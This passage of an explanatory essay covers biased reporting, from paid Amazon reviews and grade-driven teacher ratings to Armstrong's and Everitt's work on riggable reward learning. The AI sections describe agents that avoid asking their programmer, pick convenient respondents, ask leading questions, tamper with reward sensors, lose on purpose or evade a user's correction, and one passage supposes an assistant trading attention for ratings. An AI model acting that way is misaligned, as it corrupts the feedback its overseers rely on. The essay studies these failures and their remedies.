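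The firm rarely gives officials cash, because cash carries a risk of prosecution. It may instead offer them the prospect of a job, cultivate friendships with them or refrain from criticising the agency in public. These favours usually cost the firm more than they are worth to the officials. An official taken to dinner, for example, would rather have the money it cost.

Suppose that a favourable report is worth $10 to the firm and that 20% of any side payment is lost on the way. The firm will spend at most $10, so the agency can receive at most $8. Congress must therefore offer at least $8 for disclosing bad evidence, or the firm can outbid it. In Laffont and Tirole's notation, each dollar the agency receives costs the firm 1 + *λ* dollars, which is $1.25 here, and 10/1.25 = 8.

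If bad evidence turns up in a quarter of cases, Congress pays an average of $2 per case for honest reports. It can pay less by making a favourable report worth less to the firm. If such a report is worth only $5 to the firm, a reward of $4 is enough. Laffont and Tirole find that organisations should respond to the threat of collusion in this way, although it means giving the firm weaker incentives to cut its costs. An outsider would then see no bribes, even though the possibility of bribery had shaped the arrangement.

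Tirole cites the sociologist Michel Crozier's studies of a French accounting agency and the state tobacco monopoly as evidence that such coalitions exist. Managers there struggled to learn from foremen what was happening in the workshops, because the foremen mostly sided with the employees. Tirole also argues that long relationships make collusion easier to sustain, which may explain why organisations use outside consultants and move civil servants between posts.

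### When there is no evidence to disclose

The $8 reward works because the agency cannot collect it without proof. A person reporting her own values has no proof to show or hide, so she can collect a reward whichever answer it is offered for.

An app store might want honest ratings while an app maker secretly offers users a gift they value at $8 for giving five stars. The store could pay $8 for a one-star rating, but users would earn the same for one star as for five. If it paid $9, satisfied users would have a reason to give one star. The store can shift the bias in either direction, but it cannot pay only the dissatisfied users, because only users know whether they are satisfied.

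Competition between payers is unlikely to solve the problem. If one company pays for praise and its rival pays for criticism, the rating may show only who paid more. Laffont and Tirole likewise find that inefficiencies caused by several interest groups can add up instead of cancelling out.

Tirole allows one exception for reports that a supervisor can forge. The owner can tie the engineer's pay to a later outcome that depends on quality, such as customer complaints. An app store might similarly use crash records to check a claim that an app is reliable, but not a claim about what a user values.

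The side-payment calculation still applies when people report their values. The store can protect honest answers without knowing what any user thinks. It can make a five-star rating less valuable to the maker, or make gifts riskier and more expensive to deliver, so that fewer gifts are large enough to overcome a user's reluctance to lie.

### Reviews that must be positive

Sellers on Amazon buy favourable reviews on a large scale. Between October 2019 and June 2020, researchers followed private Facebook groups where sellers recruited reviewers, and identified about 1,500 products promoted there. Sellers typically asked reviewers to buy the product, post a five-star review and then collect a refund through PayPal. For about 15% of the products, sellers also paid a commission, which averaged $6.24. The average product price was $33, so the free product was usually most of the reward.

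The researchers tracked these products' ratings and sales, along with the reviews of about 2,700 competing products. After recruitment began, the average weekly rating rose from 4.3 to 4.5 stars and the number of reviews nearly doubled. When recruitment ended, ratings fell below their starting level and the share of one-star reviews rose by about 70%. This suggests that the paid reviews had misled buyers, although some of the one-star reviewers may have been trying to bring down an inflated average. The researchers also used a temporary change in how Amazon deleted reviews to test the effect on sales, and found that buying reviews increased sales substantially.

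Shoppers are in the same position as the investor who doesn't know about the bonus. Paid reviewers buy the product, so Amazon labels their reviews as verified purchases, and sellers encourage them to write at length and add photographs. Amazon eventually deleted 43% of the reviews for products in the sample, compared with 23% for products whose sellers the researchers had not seen recruiting reviewers. But half of the deleted reviews had been up for 53 days or more, while most recruitment campaigns lasted less than a month. *Five Stars Only* (Osborne, 2026) describes sellers who still use Facebook to trade free products or commissions for five-star reviews.

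The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, has banned these deals. Its *Trade Regulation Rule on the Use of Consumer Reviews and Testimonials* (2024) took effect in October 2024. One provision, *Buying positive or negative consumer reviews* (2024), prohibits businesses from offering any incentive in exchange for reviews "expressing a particular sentiment, whether positive or negative". The ban applies even if the business only implies the condition. The FTC's *2025 Fake Review Warning Template* (2025), a standard letter to businesses, gives the example of a gift card offered only for five-star reviews. According to FTC guidance, review brokers and advertising agencies can also be liable.

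The rule bans the bonus *br* in the tester's payment but allows a flat fee. A business may pay for reviews if it pays as much for one star as for five. A flat fee doesn't change which answer pays best, though it may change who answers. The National Law Review adds that a business may reward a review that it merely expects to be positive, so it can still benefit from the reviewer's gratitude.

Requiring a five-star review in exchange for a reward is unlawful even if the reward is disclosed, according to the National Law Review. The investor's problem suggests a good reason for this. Shoppers can learn from a note that the reviewer received a free product, but they also need to know what she would have written without it.

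The rule was still in force in October 2026, when Everything-PR's *FTC Fake Review Rule* (2026) listed a maximum civil penalty of $53,088 per violation. Sellers can also distort an average rating without paying reviewers. In November 2026, Newsroom America (2026) reported that the fashion retailer SHEIN would pay $100 million to settle FTC allegations, including one that it had suppressed negative reviews.

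### Students who rate the teachers who grade them

A benefit can affect a respondent's rating even if she would receive the benefit regardless of her answer. Many colleges ask students to rate their teachers, who also decide the students' grades. Students with high grades tend to give high ratings, but this could be because good teachers help their students learn more.

In *The Effects of an Anti-Grade-Inflation Policy at Wellesley College*, Butcher, McEwan and Weerapana (2014) studied a rule change at Wellesley, a women's college near Boston. In 2004, the college capped the average grade in most introductory and intermediate courses at a B+. Departments that graded generously had to become stricter. Economics and most of the sciences were already below the cap, so they did not have to change their grading.

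Compared with unaffected departments, grades in the affected ones fell by about 0.17 points, and students' ratings of their teachers fell by 0.11 on a four-point scale. The share of students who strongly recommended their teacher fell by about five percentage points from 61%, and the share who did not recommend their teacher rose from about 5% to 7%. The policy changed how teachers graded, but presumably not how well they taught. Enrolment in the affected courses also fell by nearly a fifth, so the mix of students giving ratings may have changed, although Butcher and colleagues found no significant change in students' initial test scores.

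Wellesley does not link a student's ratings of her teachers to her academic record, so teachers had little opportunity to explicitly trade grades for praise. The college also delays access to final grades for students who haven't submitted their ratings. This rewards students for answering without favouring any answer, and nearly all of them respond. Their ratings were presumably a response to marks on earlier work and to a grading policy that everyone knew about.

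Other studies also suggest that students' ratings depend on what they know about their grades. Cho, Baek and Cho (2015), in *Why do good performing students highly rate their instructors?*, compared students who happened to see their grades before rating with students who did not. Those whose grades were better than expected rated their teachers higher, and those whose grades were worse than expected rated them lower. Lin, in *A Closer Look at the Relationship between Grades and Teacher Evaluation*, gave a midterm exam to one group of students but not to another. Grades were significantly associated with ratings only in the group that had received midterm results.

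The effect of grades on teacher ratings may be modest. *Good teaching and good grades. Can you buy pedagogy?* (Garrouste and Le Saout, 2019) examined almost 100 courses at a French institution over seven years and found that better grades led to only slightly better ratings. Deliberate retaliation also seems uncommon. In a survey of 143 college students, 8% admitted to taking revenge through their ratings. A student pleased with her grade may sincerely think better of the teacher, and her rating is then honest but still depends on something other than the teaching.

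### Rewards from AI companies and AI systems

At least one AI company has offered users a direct reward for praise. Lunabot's *7-day trials are offered for 5-star reviews* offers a free week of its AI assistant to users who give the assistant five stars in a browser's extension store. Users have to email a screenshot of the review so the company can check the answer before it gives the reward, much as Amazon sellers do. An American business that made this offer today would break the FTC's rule.

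Other companies have paid for feedback without asking for praise. A Tom's Guide writer earned $6 in about half an hour from Yupp, a service that rewards users for feedback on different models' answers (*This AI chatbot pays per prompt*). Under its *ChatGPT Feedback Contest Rules*, OpenAI offered up to twenty participants $500 each in credits for its services. Any such contest gives entrants a reason to guess what the judges want to hear, even if its rules don't favour positive feedback.

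People designed all of these offers. There seems to be no documented case of an AI system offering a user something on its own initiative in return for a favourable rating or answer. This is only weak evidence that it has never happened, because such an offer would be made in a private conversation and could be hard to recognise. For example, an assistant helping with a book might suggest that a good rating would help it give the user's next chapter more attention.

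Models also get good ratings by pleasing users, but this influence differs from a direct reward, which depends on the answer. A Lunabot user who gives three stars doesn't get the free week. A novelist who reads a flattering comment has already enjoyed it before she rates it, so she loses nothing by giving it a thumbs-down. If she gives a thumbs-up, she may be reporting her satisfaction honestly. Replacing conditional rewards with a flat fee would not change her rating, because no reward was attached to it.

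## Agents that learn their goals by asking and prefer some answers

Sellers pay for five-star reviews to make money, but an AI system that learns its goal by asking can have an incentive to get a particular answer even when nobody profits from it. The answer sets the system's goal, and some goals are easier to achieve than others. Suppose the writing assistant gains a point for each comment that fits the kind of advice a user asked for. If it writes flattery well and criticism badly, it gains more points from users who answer "flattering".

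Designers still have good reasons to build systems that ask. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) points out that a system should do better if it keeps revising its goal as it works, partly by asking its designer about outcomes it is unsure of, than if the designer has to specify the goal in advance. The theory in this section concerns agents, its term for systems that learn a goal and pursue it at the same time. An agent "prefers" an action only in the sense that its formula gives that action a higher expected score.

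### Cake or death

Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, borrows his main example from a sketch by the comedian Eddie Izzard. An agent thinks its proper goal is equally likely to be baking cakes or killing people. It can either make one cake or cause three deaths. Each cake is worth 1 under the cake goal, each death is worth 1 under the death goal, and nothing else has value under either goal. Before acting, the agent can ask its programmer which goal is right, without penalty, and it will fully accept the answer.

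The agent compares its options with a formula that goes back to the researcher Daniel Dewey:

value of action *a* = Σ*w* P(*w* | *e*, *a*) × Σ*u* P(*u* is correct | *w*) × *u*(*w*)

Here *e* is the evidence so far, *w* is a way the world might turn out and *u* is a possible goal. The agent works out how good each outcome would be under each goal, weights the goals by how likely they are to be correct in that outcome, and averages over the outcomes.

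If the agent doesn't ask, it causes three deaths, because it values them at 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 and a cake at only 0.5. If it asks without knowing what the programmer will say, it has an even chance of making one cake, which it will then value at 1, or causing three deaths, which it will then value at 3. Armstrong's earlier post *Cake, or death!* calculates that asking is therefore worth 2, so the agent asks.

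Suppose the agent has worked out from earlier observations that the programmer will say "cake". If it asks, it will make one cake, worth 1. If it doesn't ask, it stays split between the two goals and can still cause three deaths, for an expected value of 1.5. So it kills three people without asking, even though it has enough information to know that its programmer would object.

If cake were the easier goal, the same agent would be too eager to ask. If it could choose between three cakes and one death, hearing "cake" would be worth 3 and staying uncertain would be worth 1.5, so the agent would give up almost 1.5 units of value to get the programmer to say "cake".

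Armstrong distinguishes this problem from a simpler mistake, in which the agent judges its later actions by its present goals. Such an agent values a future cake at 0.5 even in the outcome where the programmer says cake is right. Asking then gives it an even chance of 0.5 or 1.5, which averages 1, so it refuses to ask even when it has no idea what the answer will be. Dewey's formula avoids this mistake by weighting the goals separately in each outcome, but the formula does not help with an agent that foresees the answer.

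Refusing to ask is the crudest way for an agent to avoid an unwelcome answer. Armstrong lists others that an agent with a good model of its respondents could use. It could choose whom to ask, wait until they were tired, ask leading questions, or pick hypothetical cases that tend to produce the answer it prefers. At the extreme, it could bribe or threaten a respondent, or take over the communication channel and supply the answer itself.

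### Conservation of expected ethics

The agent's error is that hearing the programmer say "cake" changes its goal, but knowing that he would say it does not. Beliefs about facts don't work this way in a consistent reasoner. If you are certain that tomorrow's newspaper will convince you that a bridge has closed, you should be convinced already. More generally, for any claim *h* and any observation that could come out as *o* or not-*o*,

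P(*h*) = P(*h* | *o*) × P(*o*) + P(*h* | not-*o*) × P(not-*o*)

The left side is your current belief, and the right side is the average of the beliefs you might hold after looking. You can expect to learn something by looking, but not that it will raise or lower your belief on average.

Armstrong asks the same of goals. For every goal *u* and every action *a*, the expected probability that *u* is correct after taking *a* must equal its probability now:

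E[P(*u* is correct | *a*)] = P(*u* is correct)

He calls this conservation of expected ethics. An agent that doesn't know the answer satisfies it, because asking moves the probability of the cake goal from 0.5 to either 1 or 0 with equal chances, so the average is still 0.5. The agent that foresees "cake" violates it, because asking would raise the probability from 0.5 to 1. To satisfy it, that agent would have to be certain of the cake goal before asking. It would then assign no value to three deaths and have no reason to avoid the question.

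This first version of the condition is too weak. Suppose the agent can make three of one thing or one of the other, and will find out which is the easy one before it has to act. If it asks nothing about its goals, it will make three of whatever is easy, for an expected value of 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. Suppose a reliable source would tell it that the right goal is the hard one. It would then make only one of the right thing, for a value of 1, so it avoids the source. Yet the agent satisfies the condition, because nothing favours cake over death and the expected probability of each goal stays at 0.5 whether or not it listens.

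The source's statement mixes a fact with a value. It leaves the overall probability of the cake goal alone, but it changes that probability *given* that cake is easy, from 0.5 to 0. Armstrong's stronger condition therefore requires conservation given any fact *h*:

E[P(*u* is correct | *h*, *a*)] = P(*u* is correct | *h*)

If death turns out to be easy, an agent that meets this condition and knows what the source would say already gives the death goal no chance of being correct. It will make the hard thing whether or not it listens to the source.

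Armstrong admits that he doesn't know how to build such an agent, and that the condition may be too strong to be useful. He also offers a cruder design that does without probabilities over goals. The agent pursues a goal *u* until a signal switches it to a goal *v*, and its score changes at that moment to

*v* − E(*v*) + E(*u*)

where E(*v*) is what it expects to achieve under the new goal and E(*u*) is what it would have expected under the old one. If it expected 1.5 before and expects 1 now, the extra terms add 0.5 and its expected total stays at 1.5. It gains nothing by blocking the signal or by provoking it. But it also has no reason to ask questions, or to keep the mechanism for changing its goal in working order. And it would sacrifice any amount of what it is going to value later for a slight gain in what it values now.

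*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) turns the conservation principle into a restriction that a program can check. In one example, a chess program assigns a probability of ⅔ to losing being bad (−1) and ⅓ to losing being the goal (+1). It can also tamper with the sensor that reports its reward. Without the restriction, it loses on purpose and sets the sensor to report +1, because a reward after a loss proves that losing was the goal. Everitt and Hutter allow only actions for which the probability of observing each reward matches the probability implied by the program's beliefs about the goal. Tampering fails this test because it makes +1 certain after a loss, while the program's beliefs give it a probability of ⅓. Losing without tampering has an expected value of ⅔ × (−1) + ⅓ × 1 = −⅓, so the restricted program tries not to lose. Their proof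 covers a single action followed by a single reward.

### A child who asks a parent

A commenter on *Cake, or death!* noticed that the problem seems to disappear if a "world" includes what the programmer would say if asked. In Armstrong's set-up, an agent that doesn't ask is in a world where nobody has said anything, so what it knows about the answer never affects its goal. If the would-be answer were already a fact about the world, the agent could learn it from any source, and refusing to ask would not change it.

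*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) develops a similar idea into a general theory. Its example is a child who wonders whether to become a banker or a doctor and will do whatever the first parent she asks tells her to do. Banking is easier to succeed in, so she gets a reward of 10 if her goal is banking and 1 if it is medicine.

A learning process, in this theory, is any rule that turns what the learner has done and seen into probabilities for each goal. Even "adopt whatever goal you write down for yourself" counts. A process is *riggable* if the learner's actions can change the conclusion it should expect to reach, and *unriggable* if they can't. It is *uninfluenceable* if the conclusion comes from facts about the world that the learner can discover but not change. Formally, there must be a fixed rule that assigns probabilities to goals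 in each possible environment *μ*, such that after any history *h*

P(goal | *h*) = Σ*μ* P(goal | *μ*) × P(*μ* | *h*)

An environment here is a full account of how the world would respond to each action the learner might take, including what each parent would say. The learner's actions affect only how much it finds out about which environment it is in.

The child always follows the same rule, but what she believes about her parents determines which kind of process it is.

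| What the child believes about the answers | Chance of "banker" from mother | Chance of "banker" from father | Kind of process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parents agree, and "banker" and "doctor" are equally likely | ½ | ½ | Uninfluenceable |
| All four pairs of answers are equally likely | ½ | ½ | Unriggable but influenceable |
| Mother will say "banker" and father "doctor" | 1 | 0 | Riggable |

A daughter might choose her career by asking one of her parents. If the parents agree, there is a fact about which career is right for her, and asking either of them reveals it. If she knows that her mother will say "banker" and her father "doctor", she learns nothing by asking, and she picks her career by picking which parent to ask. The post *rigging is a form of wireheading* gives another example that can be rigged, in which a bot gains whenever a user types the correct password. If the bot can also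 talk to users, its best move is to tell all of them the password.

When all four pairs are equally likely, she can't raise the odds of banking, but no fact about the world determines the conclusion. Suppose her mother would say "banker" and her father "doctor". Hearing "banker" from her mother makes banking certain, so banking must be right in every environment where her mother would say it, including this one. By the same reasoning, hearing "doctor" from her father means medicine must be right here too, but no fixed rule can assign both careers to the same environment.

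In a chess example from Armstrong and colleagues, a coin flip decides whether an agent plays white or black, and its goal is for its own side to win. Before the flip, the agent can reverse the goal so that it wants the other side to win. The chance that it ends up wanting white to win is one-half either way, which makes the process unriggable. But losing is much easier than winning, so the agent still reverses the goal and loses on purpose.

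### From unriggable to uninfluenceable

Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, because an agent that can only discover a fact cannot expect to push its conclusion in a chosen direction. Armstrong and colleagues also prove a partial converse. For any unriggable process, they can construct an uninfluenceable process that gives the agent the same chance of making each observation and, after each complete history, the same goal on average. The new process may need a different set of possible environments.

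The post *why unriggable almost implies uninfluenceable* explains the theorem with a ghost that has already decided what the child should become and will possess whichever parent she asks. Each parent again has a one-half chance of saying "banker", so the child cannot tell this situation from the one in which all four pairs of answers are equally likely. But with the ghost, either parent's answer would reveal the same fact, the ghost's opinion, which existed before she asked.

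The two situations differ once she gets more information. If she finds her mother's diary and learns that her mother would say "banker", then asking her mother is certain to lead to banking, while asking her father gives only an even chance of it, so the process has become riggable. If she finds the ghost's diary, her expectations about both parents change together, and she still can't steer the result. When no underlying fact determines the answers, learning is therefore unriggable only if the probabilities happen to match, and almost any new evidence will upset that match.

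The theorem does not guarantee that the agent has learned the right thing. Two equivalent processes recommend the same behaviour, so the uninfluenceable counterpart of the chess example also has the agent losing on purpose. *Learning and manipulating learning*, a companion post to the 2020 paper, makes a similar point with the puzzle of two guards, one who lies and one who tells the truth. An agent that must immediately ask a random guard and believe the reply is learning a real fact, though half the time it will get human preferences backwards. An agent that first works out which guard is honest, and adopts his answer only once it is sure, has a riggable process, even though it sounds more careful. If it is nearly sure that the honest guard will say "cake", and death is easier, it can walk away before it becomes certain and so never adopt that answer.

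### Losing under every goal

A riggable process can lead an agent to do worse by the standard of every goal it is considering. Suppose the child knows that her mother will say "banker" and her father "doctor", and that asking her mother lowers her reward by 1 whichever career is right. She still asks her mother, because the banker standard is easier to do well by: she gets 10 − 1 = 9 as a banker, against 1 as a doctor if she asks her father. But asking her father would have given her 10 instead of 9 if banking is right, and 1 instead of 0 if medicine is right.

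Armstrong and colleagues prove that an agent with an unriggable process never makes such a sacrifice when it acts optimally. They also show that for every riggable process, goals can be reassigned to its possible conclusions so that the best policy includes such a sacrifice. An agent with a riggable process may therefore have no reason to throw value away under its present goals, but it would under some others.

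The researchers trained agents in a small grid to see these problems in practice. The agent starts with money one square above it, a stethoscope one square below, its father one square to the west and its mother two squares to the east. Collecting the money gives a reward of 10 if the goal is banking, collecting the stethoscope gives 1 if the goal is medicine, and each move subtracts 0.1. The agent adopts the answer of the first parent it visits. Until then, it gives each goal a weight of one-half. The researchers stipulated that the mother's answer is correct, and compared this agent with another whose goal was always what the mother would say.

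In one version, the mother always says "banker" and the father always says "doctor". The comparison agent goes straight up to the money and scores 9.9. The ordinary agent walks to its mother, asks her, and walks back to the money, scoring 9.5. It learns nothing by asking, but its rule gives full credit for the money only after someone has said "banker".

When both parents always say "doctor", the ordinary agent asks neither. It estimates that visiting its father and then fetching the stethoscope would score 0.7, while going straight to the money would score 4.9 (half of 10, minus 0.1 for the one move). It goes to the money, but the goal is in fact medicine, so the money is worth nothing and the agent's true score is −0.1. The comparison agent fetches the stethoscope and scores 0.9.

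When all four pairs of answers are equally likely, the agent can't steer the result by choosing whom to ask, but it can save steps by asking its father, who is nearer. It expects to score (9.7 + 0.7)/2 = 5.2. However, the parents disagree half the time, and then it collects the wrong thing and scores −0.3, so its true average is 2.45. The comparison agent makes the longer trip to the mother and averages 5.0. A questioner can therefore end up with the wrong goal by choosing the most convenient respondent, even if it doesn't favour any particular answer. When the parents always agree, both agents ask the father and average 5.2.

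### The answer that would have been given

The comparison agent illustrates a general remedy, which Armstrong and colleagues explain with an envelope. An agent told to maximise "the reward someone wrote in this envelope an hour ago" has an uninfluenceable goal, because it can't change the past. If the instruction refers to the reward that will be in the envelope in an hour, the agent can write its own. The designers could instead refer to what would have been in the envelope in an hour if they had never switched the agent on. The agent can still tamper with the envelope, but what it writes there is no evidence of what the envelope would otherwise have contained.

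The same construction works for any learning process. The designers choose a fixed default policy, such as "walk to the mother and ask her". For each possible environment, they work out what the agent would have seen under that policy and what the learning process would have concluded. That conclusion depends only on the environment, so the new learning process is uninfluenceable by definition, however riggable the original was. The agent can depart from the default policy, but it pursues the goal that policy would have led to.

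For the novelist, the goal might be whatever she would have answered if the assistant had asked her one neutral question before commenting on anything. The assistant would then gain nothing by swaying her with hints or praise. In the cake or death problem, the agent would no longer have a reason to avoid asking, because the programmer's answer to the default question would count whether or not the agent asked it.

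Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) use causal diagrams to reach a similar conclusion in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*. They find that, under some assumptions, the only reason an agent with such a goal has to affect the real answers is to make them more informative about the answers it would have received under the default. One assumption is that the person's answers affect nothing else the agent cares about.

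### Limits of the counterfactual remedy

This approach requires predicting an answer that nobody gave. That was easy in the grid, where the mother's answer was either known from the start or available by walking over to her. Everitt and colleagues explain that an agent can learn to make the prediction if the person's answers come from stable causes that work the same way in the actual world and the default one. An assistant that has praised the novelist for months would have to work out how she would have answered without the praise. It could use her early replies, but they may be out of date. The company could also keep some users on the default version and study their replies, but those would give an average rather than her own answer.

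The incentive to predict well can also lead an agent to seek information by unpleasant means, and the remedy does not prevent this. Everitt and colleagues give the example of an agent that forcefully interrogates the user about her preferences.

The choice of default matters just as much, because the method removes the agent's influence over its goal but not the influence of the designer, who chooses the default. Doing nothing works as a default in the envelope example, where somebody was going to write a number anyway. It doesn't work for an assistant, because then nobody would ask the novelist anything. The assistant's default must therefore include a question, and whoever words that question can make it a leading one. The remedy then preserves the bias, since the agent will pursue the answer to the leading question and ignore any answer to a fairer one. In the grid, the mother's answer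 counted as true because the researchers' default led to her. If the default had led to the father, his answer would have counted instead.

Correcting the learning process later is even harder. Armstrong and colleagues write that a learning process which people can modify while it runs "will almost certainly be riggable". An agent that can foresee a modification can usually make it more or less likely. To make the process uninfluenceable, its designers must settle nearly everything in advance, including what counts as "asking" and who counts as a "parent". If they later realise that the default question was badly worded, the agent has no reason to act on this, because their realisation is not part of what the default would have produced.

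Everitt and colleagues compare how different agents respond to correction in a grid world where the agent starts with the mistaken goal of collecting rocks. If it passes the user, she changes its goal to collecting diamonds. An agent that anticipates this change but evaluates it by its present goal avoids her and collects rocks. An agent that plans as though its present goal will last forever has no reason to avoid her, so she corrects it and it collects diamonds. An uninfluenceable learner that trusts the user seeks her out straight away. But it may dismiss an update it considers uninformative, and a flaw in its model of the user could lead it to dismiss a good one. The agent that ignores future changes accepts any correction but doesn't prepare for it, so it may do things now that conflict with a later goal.

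The remedy also protects only the conclusion about values, so the person can still be at risk. A comment under *Learning and manipulating learning* describes a process that always concludes that the goal is to make its human teacher smile. No action changes this conclusion, so the process counts as uninfluenceable, but an agent with this goal has a strong incentive to drug the teacher. The commenter argues that the theory needs to separate the teacher's state of mind from the rest of the environment before "uninfluenceable" is an accurate name for its safety property. Armstrong and colleagues never claim that uninfluenceable learning finds a good goal, but the objection shows that a system can ask questions without rigging them and still manipulate the person who answers.

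### Planning and trial and error

Whether a process is riggable depends on the process and on beliefs about the world, not on how clever the learner is, so the definitions apply to trained models as much as to ideal reasoners. But the theorems about sacrifice apply to agents that act optimally, and a weaker system may never find the predicted behaviour. The cake or death problem also assumes an agent that foresees the programmer's reply and decides whether to ask by comparing the futures in which it does and doesn't.

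Armstrong and colleagues trained the grid agents by Q-learning, a trial-and-error method that keeps a running estimate of the reward each action leads to in each situation. An agent that stopped asking its parents did so because asking had led to lower scores, not because it intended to avoid bad news. Behaviour that looks like motivated ignorance therefore requires only that the system be scored by the goal it ends up with, and that it try both asking and not asking often enough to learn which scores higher.

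Everitt and colleagues are similarly cautious about which systems their results apply to. Incentives to tamper matter mainly for systems capable enough to act on them, and they leave open whether a system must reason explicitly about cause and effect to do so. They analyze agents that learn while acting. They expect many of the results to carry over in some form to systems that gather data and learn from it in separate phases, but do not work out the details.

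Ordinary RLHF trains the reward model and the language model in separate phases. While the language model trains, nothing it writes can change the reward model, so it can't gain by influencing its own goal. Its outputs may affect annotators' judgments in the next round, but the current round's scores don't reward it for that.

A system fits the theory more closely if it asks users what they want and is then trained on how well it provided it. Suppose the writing assistant earns an average rating of 9 from users who chose flattery and 6 from users who chose blunt advice, however the question is worded. If it asks neutrally and 40% choose flattery, its average rating is 7.2. If a leading question raises that share to 80%, the average rises to 8.4. Training on these ratings would favour the leading question, even if the assistant never represented its goal or predicted users' answers.

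## Respondents who guess what the questioner wants

A leading question raises the writing assistant's ratings only if it changes what users say. Psychologists have suspected for more than a century that people adjust their answers to suit whoever is asking. In the past decade, researchers have measured this effect in tens of thousands of participants and mostly found it to be small. But the questioners in these experiments used the same wording for everyone, and none of them searched for the wording that would change answers most.

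### Good subjects

*On the social psychology of the psychological experiment* (Orne, 1962) gave the problem its modern form. Orne was studying hypnosis and needed a task so pointless that people who were not hypnotized would refuse to do it. His team gave volunteers some 2,000 sheets of random digits, each requiring 224 additions, took away their watches and told them to keep working. They were still working after five and a half hours, when the experimenter gave up. The team then told volunteers to tear each finished sheet into at least 32 pieces and start on the next. They still went on for hours, and explained afterwards that they had thought it was an endurance test or something similar. These were informal trials with three or four people in each group.

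Orne's explanation was that volunteers want the study to succeed. They try to work out its purpose and then, largely without realising, behave in ways that confirm the hypothesis. Their clues include the recruitment notice, campus gossip, the experimenter's manner and the procedure itself. Anyone who takes the same test before and after a treatment can tell that the experimenter expects a change. Asking participants afterwards whether they guessed the purpose is not much help. Admitting it may invalidate the participant's session and lose the experimenter's data, so both have a reason not to pursue the matter.

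A demand effect depends on what the respondent thinks this particular questioner wants. Social desirability bias pulls respondents towards answers that make them look good, whoever is asking. A novelist who believes that serious writers welcome criticism may say she prefers "blunt" comments even when the assistant's questions plainly favour "flattering" ones. Acquiescence is a habit of agreeing with whatever the questioner puts forward, so the novelist might agree that blunt comments help her and, ten questions later, that they hold her back.

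A questioner can separate these three biases by changing one thing at a time. If it reverses its hint, a demand effect should reverse, but the other two biases should not change. If it reverses the statement, only an acquiescent respondent will contradict herself by agreeing with both versions. Greater privacy should weaken social desirability bias because the respondent has less of an audience to impress. The biases are hard to tell apart in ordinary conversation. When an assistant remarks that most writers prefer encouragement and asks "Shall I keep it encouraging?", a user might say yes to please it or because she tends to say yes.

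### Bounds on the answer

Nobody can observe how a respondent would answer with no idea what the questioner wants, because every question contains some clue. De Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2018), in *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, add stronger clues instead of removing them, telling some participants that they expect a high answer and others that they expect a low one. If this added pressure is at least as strong as the pressure already in the question, the average answer without either pressure lies between the two groups' averages.

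Their model shows when this works. Each respondent has a belief about what the questioner wants, ranging from −1 (certain that it wants a low answer) through 0 (no idea) to +1 (certain that it wants a high one). She shifts her answer in the direction of that belief, and the more she cares about pleasing the questioner, the further she shifts it.

Suppose a company asks users how critical they would like its assistant to be, on a scale from 0 to 100. Their average answer would be 40 if they ignored what the company wanted, and certainty about what it wanted would move that average 10 points in that direction. The wording suggests that the company wants a high number, which puts their belief at 0.5, where 1 is certainty, so their average answer rises by 5 points to 45. The company sees only this result and can't tell that the average would otherwise have been 40.

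Now the company announces to half of its users that it expects high answers, and to the other half that it expects low ones. Users combine the announcement with the original hint by Bayes' rule, which in this model gives

belief = (*c* + *d*) / (1 + *cd*)

where *c* is the strength of the hint and *d* is the strength of the announcement, with a minus sign if it calls for low answers. If *c* is 0.5 and *d* is 0.8, the first group's belief is 1.3/1.4, or about 0.93, and its average answer is 49. The second group's belief is −0.3/0.6, or −0.5, and its average is 35. The true figure of 40 lies between them.

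The method fails if users find the announcement less convincing than the hint, because the people told to expect low answers still believe, on balance, that the company wants high ones. With *d* at 0.3, the two beliefs are about 0.70 and 0.24, and the averages are 47 and 42. These bounds are tighter, so they look more precise, but the true figure lies outside them.

De Quidt and colleagues ran seven online experiments with about 19,000 participants and 11 standard tasks. The tasks included dividing money with a stranger, choosing between risky investments, deciding whether to lie for profit and tapping two keys for ten minutes. When the instructions merely stated what the researchers expected, the gap between the "high" and "low" groups averaged 0.13 standard deviations. The gap ranged from almost nothing for unpaid key-tapping to 0.29 standard deviations for deciding how much to return to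 a stranger who had trusted the participant with money. If answers on the company's scale had a standard deviation of 20 points, the average gap would be less than three points.

Other participants read a direct request, beginning "You will do us a favor if you". With this request, the average gap was 0.6 standard deviations, or 12 points on the same scale, and in one task it exceeded one standard deviation. People evidently care about pleasing a researcher they will never meet. In the key-tapping task, de Quidt and colleagues estimate that being sure the researchers wanted high effort was worth as much to participants as a 20% rise in a piece rate of one cent per 100 points.

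The evidence is mixed on whether real money makes people less willing to oblige the questioner. It should, because a distorted choice then costs them money. Participants who made choices for real stakes responded to the announcements and requests about as much as those who made hypothetical choices, and if anything slightly more. But in the key-tapping task, the direct request affected unpaid participants about 3.5 times as much as participants who earned the piece rate.

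The method also bounds differences between groups. To test whether pay raises effort, the researchers compared paid participants asked to slack off with unpaid participants asked to work hard. The paid group still did 0.23 standard deviations more work. With the milder announcements, the bounds on the effect of pay were 0.67 and 0.75 standard deviations.

### Survey experiments

Mummolo and Peterson (2018), in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, looked for the same pressure in political surveys. They repeated five well-known experiments with more than 12,000 people. In one, respondents read an article about a white supremacist group that wants to hold a rally, and they are more willing to allow the rally if the article stresses free speech. Mummolo and Peterson told some respondents the hypothesis beforehand, but this did not enlarge the effect in that experiment or the other four. In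 a later round they also offered a 25-cent bonus for answers that supported the hypothesis. The bonus sometimes made a difference, but it had no detectable effect when they pooled the results.

This is reassuring for anyone who wants to know whether the free-speech article changes minds, but less so for someone who wants to know how many people would allow the rally. Mummolo and Peterson measured whether a hint changed the difference between two groups. If a hint raised support from 40% to 50% among people who read one article, and from 55% to 65% among people who read the other, the difference would still be 15 points and they would find no effect. A questioner who asks about values usually wants to know the level of support, so the bounds from de Quidt and colleagues are more relevant.

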